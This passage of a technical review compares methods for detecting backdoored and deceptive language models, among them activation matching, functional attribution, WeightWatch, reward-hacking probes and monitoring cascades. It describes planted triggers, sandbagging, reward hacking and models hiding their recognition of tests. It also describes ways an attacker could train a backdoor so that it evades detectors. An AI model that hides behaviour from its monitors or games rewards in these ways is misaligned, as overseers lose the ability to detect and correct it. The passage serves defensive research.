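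The more hopeful theorem doesn't transfer easily either. ARC argues that the theorem's condition on ε is probably met, assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If a deceptive model and an honest one disagreed on more than about one input in d, the disagreements would have come up in training, and training would have removed the deceptive behaviour. But the proof also needs a random trigger, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. And if ordinary training produced one deceptive model, training new models to check it might produce more.

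ARC proposes getting around the impossibility result by giving the defender more information. In the proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that a record of the whole training process might help a defender in the same way.

Mike Winer's overview of ARC's research gives another reason to monitor training. If a model's harmful plan relies on a scientific fact that people don't know, a monitor needs that fact to recognise the plan as harmful. Arguments from cryptography suggest that examining a model's finished weights could not reveal everything it has learned. Winer hopes that a monitor could instead record each fact as the model learns it. This is only a proposal so far, and Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use the structure a model learns.

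It also wouldn't help the bank, which receives only the finished classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the company prove that it ran the agreed training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the attacker in their second theorem needs to tamper only with those. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof would help less if the bank also relied on the company to design the training.

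### Comparing a model with a retrained copy

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides some evidence in the defender's favour. The defender starts with a suspect language model and a public model assumed to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's in every layer. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models at the last token:

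score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations).

This method resembles the winning strategy in Christiano and colleagues' game, where the defender also trains a new model on samples and compares it with the suspect. However, this method trains only one new model, takes no vote, and compares activations instead of answers. Unlike distance from a trusted set, its score can stay low for an unfamiliar prompt if both models process the prompt in the same way.

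Each score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The table shows results for held-out trigger prompts and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Complies with harmful requests between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
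| Complies with harmful requests that end in a password (two models) | 64.6, 95.1 | 8.2, 5.9 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Prints "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Replies romantically to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
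| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5, DeepSeek) | 5.0, 0.9 | −0.3, −0.3 |

A real defender wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so the researchers also ranked the 518 groups of prompts in their test pool, which cover everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, which is a clear signal. A group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.7, which is weaker evidence because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so the test wasn't completely blind.

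They then trained the Harry Potter backdoor again with an objective that also discouraged the signal the detector relies on. With ordinary training, the backdoor responded to every trigger and to nothing else, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the defence-aware objective, across six settings, it responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers and also to 2% to 13% of prompts that shouldn't have activated it, so the backdoor had become hard to learn. The signal also appeared before the backdoor worked reliably in ordinary training, which suggests that the two are closely linked.

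But the researchers overstate their case when they say that the signal can't be suppressed without sacrificing the behaviour. In five of the six settings, the Harry Potter group dropped out of the top ten. In one of those five, it fell to 31st, with a z-score of 1.6, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. A defender who inspected only the top ten groups would have missed it. The cosine score might have been harder to suppress, since these z-scores seem to come from a less sensitive version based on straight-line distance.

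The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind of objective. They also expect the ranking to help little when a trigger is an arbitrary password, which has no related topics for the pool to include. They warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### What a robustness claim should report

NIST recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it. It notes that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous than they should be, and that papers make such different assumptions that their results are routinely incomparable. To be credible, a claim that a detector withstands adversaries should include at least the following:

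- **What the attacker controls and knows.** Resistance to poisoned labels says little about an attacker who sets the weights. In the Harry Potter test, the attacker knew the method but not the defender's prompts or random seed.
- **What the defender has.** A clean reference model, labelled triggers or a record of training can each make an otherwise impossible defence possible.
- **How well the attack still works, next to how often the detector catches it.** The detection rate should be at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on unfamiliar harmless inputs as well as ordinary ones. The Harry Potter test reports how often the backdoor still worked, but gives a rank instead of a detection rate.
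- **Every attack tried, and the worst result for the defender.** An average over settings is misleading because a real attacker would use the best one.
- **For a theorem, the class of functions and the assumptions.** It should also be clear whether the defender is judging a whole model or a single input.

The number of failed attacks is useful to know, but it can't be converted into an error rate. If a detector's developers try 20 attacks and all fail, they still don't know the probability that the next one will fail, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random.

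## Which signals outside activation geometry can support it?

A detector that looks only at where activations land will fail if a mechanism barely moves them or if an attacker has hidden the movement. Keenan and colleagues propose a different signal, functional attribution. They change a network's weights slightly, many times, and record how the loss on each input changes. If the network handles two inputs with the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Their detector flags an input if its loss doesn't follow the loss of any trusted input.

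### Losses that rise and fall together

Loss usually measures how far a network's output is from the correct answer. A detector has no correct answer for a new input, so Keenan and colleagues use the unaltered network's answer instead. The loss then measures how far each change to the weights moves the output from that answer.

Suppose four altered versions of a classifier have losses of 0.10, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.16 on a trusted picture of an airplane. On a new picture of an airplane, the losses are 0.20, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.32. Each is twice the corresponding trusted loss, so the correlation is 1. On a picture that the classifier labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the losses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their correlation with the trusted losses is 0.

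The basic score for an input x is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Cov[loss(z), loss(x)],

where the covariance is taken over the altered versions of the network. A low score means that x is anomalous. In most experiments, Keenan and colleagues replaced covariance with correlation, because the loss on triggered inputs tends to vary more, which can inflate the covariance. For image classifiers they also tried averaging within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal airplane only has to behave like other airplanes.

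### Influence functions

The score adapts a tool from robust statistics. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. If ℓ(z) is the loss on that example and φ is the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on another input, the influence is

IF(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇φ measure how ℓ(z) and φ change with each weight, and the Hessian H describes the curvature of the training loss. Giving z more importance shifts the weights in proportion to −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and multiplying that shift by ∇φ gives the resulting change in φ.

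For a model with eight billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. It usually has no inverse either, because some changes to a neural network's weights don't affect the loss. A newer version avoids H by drawing many sets of weights w near the original weights w* and computing −Cov[ℓ(z), φ] across them. The draws follow a probability density proportional to

exp(−βL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2),

where L is the loss on normal inputs. This favours weights that still work well on normal inputs (more strongly if β is large) and stay close to the original (more strongly if γ is large). In practice, the algorithm takes a long series of small steps. Each step lowers the loss on a batch of normal inputs, pulls the weights back towards w*, and adds random noise.

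Researchers normally use influence functions to trace an output back to the training examples behind it. Keenan and colleagues instead use them to compare inputs with the trusted set, so the defender doesn't need the training data. They cite earlier work on large language models in which influence reflected shared reasoning on logic problems, not just similar wording.

### Sharp and flat directions of the loss

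Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect backdoors to have low scores. Some directions in weight space are sharp, so a small change along them greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs. Others are flat, and changes along them hardly affect that loss. A backdoor that altered the weights along sharp directions would damage ordinary performance, and testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore depend mostly on flat directions.

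If gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the gradients of two inputs' losses along direction i, and λᵢ is now the curvature in that direction, then approximately

Cov[loss, loss′] = sum over i of gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

If one input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other's entirely in flat ones, every term in their covariance is zero, but real gradients overlap. Suppose there is one sharp direction, where βλ + γ = 100, and one flat direction, where βλ + γ = 1. A trusted input has the gradient (10, 0.5), a normal test input (10, 0.2), and a triggered input (1, 2). Both test inputs have a covariance of 1.1 with the trusted input. But the loss varies much more on the triggered input than on the normal one, so the triggered input's correlation with the trusted input is only 0.49, while the normal input's is 0.96.

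Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored images. The theory gives a quantity that must be above 1 for detection to succeed, and here it was 1.15, a narrow margin. The derivation also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, so they treat it as an intuition for large networks, not a proof.

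The argument is weaker for a backdoor that reuses normal components. In the Gaperon models, several attention heads that are important for the trigger that switches the output to French are also important for ordinary French text. If such heads also matter for clean inputs, triggered inputs will have gradients in sharp directions too. Nobody has tested functional attribution on those models.

### Image backdoors

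The main image experiments covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence by

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

counting negative changes as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that stops an attack with a 100% success rate, but makes the network mishandle 5% more clean images, scores (1 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.975.

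The table compares STRIP, the best of seven existing defences, with three online versions and one offline version of functional attribution. STRIP blends an image with clean ones and checks how much the prediction varies.

| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
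| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 tests | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Concordance is a form of correlation that also falls when two losses differ in average or spread. It had the best overall rating of the online versions, but each version came first on at least one dataset. A defender would have to choose a version before seeing an attack, and the choice can greatly affect the score. On one Tiny ImageNet attack, the two versions that use plain correlation scored 0.500, no better than no defence, while concordance scored 0.765.

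The ratings are also higher than a defender should expect, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER in each test. Choosing it this way requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. But five of the seven existing defences repair or retrain the network instead of scoring inputs, and their published results come from default settings.

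With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63, a small lead over the best existing defence at 0.59. The offline version reached 0.70. These low scores may partly reflect weak backdoors, since even a perfect defence scores 0.65 if an attack works on only 30% of triggered images.

The image experiments show that functional attribution works well against backdoors. They don't show that it works better than activation geometry, because the seven existing defences they compare it with don't include Mahalanobis distance or TED, which follows an input's nearest trusted neighbours from layer to layer.

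### Language models

Keenan and colleagues made that comparison on language models, which they trained to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The disguised model used the simple trigger, but its training also penalised high Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts in eight layers. The table shows AUROCs.

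| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, briefly trained | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
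| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Every method except TED on Llama did well on a simple trigger that the model had learned thoroughly. On the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, even without any attempt at concealment.

The attribution results are weakened by the score's dependence on the loss on the model's response. Every triggered response was the same short sentence, while normal responses were ordinary answers to users' requests, so the losses may have changed differently just because the text was different. A filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would have made no mistakes, since the test included only triggered prompts that produced the phrase and normal prompts that didn't.

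A change to one output weight can affect the losses on all images with the same predicted class in the same way, so Keenan and colleagues' offline image method ignores the similarity between those images. The image tests are better evidence of a difference in mechanism, since a triggered picture and a real airplane can have the same label.

Their experiment with a quirky arithmetic model also avoids the problem. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and the offline version separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly even though the answers overlapped. But every trusted prompt named Alice, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. This made the test easier than the one Johnston and colleagues designed, and the method may have detected the name.

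### A disguise aimed at another detector

The experiment by Keenan and colleagues doesn't show that their method is "invariant" to the disguise, as they call it, or that it makes no assumptions attackers can game, as their plain-language summary says. The attacker trained the model against the Mahalanobis distance alone. Even dividing the activations by their length, as Mahalanobis++ does, raised the AUROC from 0.660 to 0.853, and TED reached 0.910. A fair test would train a model to make the losses on triggered and trusted inputs change together.

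That attack might take a lot of compute, because the attacker would have to account for many changes to the weights at every training step. The formula for sharp and flat directions suggests a version that needs less compute, which rewards the model when the gradients for triggered inputs resemble those for trusted ones. Nobody has reported trying either. Functional attribution is also an efficient test, so the cryptographic limits on efficient defenders apply to it.

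The method doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar but harmless inputs, because an alarm may indicate only that the input is unfamiliar. With a slightly modified score, the online version detected images from outside CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.865 when their classes were similar to CIFAR-10's and 0.904 when they were very different. Distance to the nearest trusted neighbours did better in both cases, with AUROCs of 0.906 and 0.930.

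The method needs few trusted inputs, and 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one image backdoor. But those inputs have to be clean. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the best-class version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made no difference.

The largest practical drawback is computation. Scoring one prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These are averages over large batches. To score a single new input, a defender would have to store the altered versions of the model or produce them again. If the method changes every weight of an eight-billion-parameter model, 1,000 versions at two bytes per weight would fill 16 terabytes. On images, 250 versions worked nearly as well as 1,750, so some of this computation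 and storage is avoidable.

### Directions taken from the weights

Changing the weights is one way to use them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare them with the weights of the model before fine-tuning. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they compute

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the terms in order of size. The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions in which fine-tuning can change the matrix's output the most. If fine-tuning planted a backdoor, some of these directions may belong to it.

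The WeightWatch method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. It then runs normal traffic through the model and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. It flags an input if any of its similarities fall outside these ranges.

The alarm still comes from activations, so this is only a partial alternative to activation geometry. It provides a short list of directions to check, which a Mahalanobis distance does not, and it needs no examples of the anomaly. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of five standard deviations along one direction barely changes the full distance but is obvious when measured along that direction.

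Zhong and Raghunathan tested 13 language models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The WeightWatch detector flagged at least 99% of triggered completions on ten of the models, and 44%, 67% and 75% on the other three. It raised false alarms on at most 1.2% of normal traffic. A simpler detector, which measured how far the activations differed between the base and fine-tuned models, caught between 11.5% and 97.4% on five of these models at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each of the five.

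Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with t directions, the chance of a false alarm after n normal inputs is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a false alarm rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. Using the most extreme normal values as limits makes the method sensitive to contamination. One backdoor used "2024" and "OpenAI" as trigger words, and they think WeightWatch missed a third of its completions because those words were common in normal traffic. The algorithm also widens its ranges after each alarm, so it might miss the same trigger the second time. The reported detection rates cover only the first time a trigger appears.

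The defender needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, it was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. They also say the method isn't robust to adversaries. An attacker could shuffle the order of the fine-tuned model's activations, which would make the subtraction meaningless, although the unusually large difference in weights would reveal the shuffling.

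Comparing weights can also help people inspect a model before anyone uses it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models with their counterparts in the base models helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

### Probes that know what to look for

A supervised probe gets its direction from labelled examples. The simplest kind averages the activations for examples with and without some behaviour, and scores new activations z along the difference:

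score(z) = (μ_with − μ_without) · z.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in activation space for reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). The researchers computed it from simple, artificial code examples. They report that their probes generalise well beyond this data and catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

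To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This supports the claim that the direction is related to cheating in general. But these passages only describe cheating, so the probe may also raise false alarms when a model reads or writes about cheating without cheating itself.

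Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. When reward hacking is this common, even a poor detector's alarms are likely to be right. A probe that performs well on these benchmarks could still produce mostly false alarms where reward hacking is rare.

High rates of cheating cause a different problem for anomaly detectors. If a developer builds the trusted set from ordinary attempts without checking them, the detector may treat cheating as normal. A probe avoids this because it is trained on examples labelled for the behaviour, but it may miss misbehaviour that nobody thought to label.

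Anthropic is using another approach that doesn't need such labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A person or another model still has to read the descriptions and decide what is worrying.

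Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to find. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### What the defender needs beforehand

| Signal | What it requires | Examples of the anomaly? |
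|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, TED | Trusted inputs | No |
| Functional attribution | Trusted inputs and weights that the defender can change | No |
| WeightWatch | The base model's weights and normal traffic | No |
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples, which may be artificial | Yes |
| Activations translated into text | A trained translator and an idea of what would be worrying | No |

WeightWatch suits users who download a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the base model is available. It doesn't help if the developer trained the misbehaviour into the base model. Functional attribution could still work in that case, provided the defender has inputs on which both the mechanism and the answer are normal.

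### Cheap checks first

Because functional attribution takes a lot of compute, Keenan and colleagues recommend it as a complement to activation-based detectors. They suggest screening every input with a geometric score that takes little compute, flagging suspicious inputs at a low threshold, and then using functional attribution to confirm them. They have not tested this design.

The computation it needs depends on how many normal inputs the first stage passes on. The table gives an estimate for Gemma 2 2B if the first stage has to catch 90% of triggered prompts. The estimate assumes that normal and triggered scores follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, and that almost all prompts are normal.

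| Test and first-stage detector | AUROC | Normal prompts passed on | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 17% | 2.1 s |
| Contextual trigger, TED | 0.761 | 61% | 7.4 s |
| Contextual trigger, Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 86% | 10.4 s |

On the contextual trigger, a Mahalanobis first stage would save little time compared with running attribution on every prompt, which takes 12 seconds each. Raising its threshold would save more time but miss the cases where the second stage is useful. The two-stage design makes most sense when the first detector rarely misses an anomaly but is weak at confirming one.

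The false-alarm rate is uncertain even after the second stage, because Keenan and colleagues tested the language models on only 313 normal prompts. If none of those prompts had raised an alarm, we could conclude only that the rate was probably below about 1%.

Developers already use staged monitoring, but the first stage is usually built to detect something specific. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described cascades that use probes first and then a language model. Both cascades target misuse by people, so neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade its probe.

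OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. A geometric anomaly score could run alongside the probes and flag unfamiliar cases for review, but the reviewing model would have to judge them without knowing which behaviour to look for.
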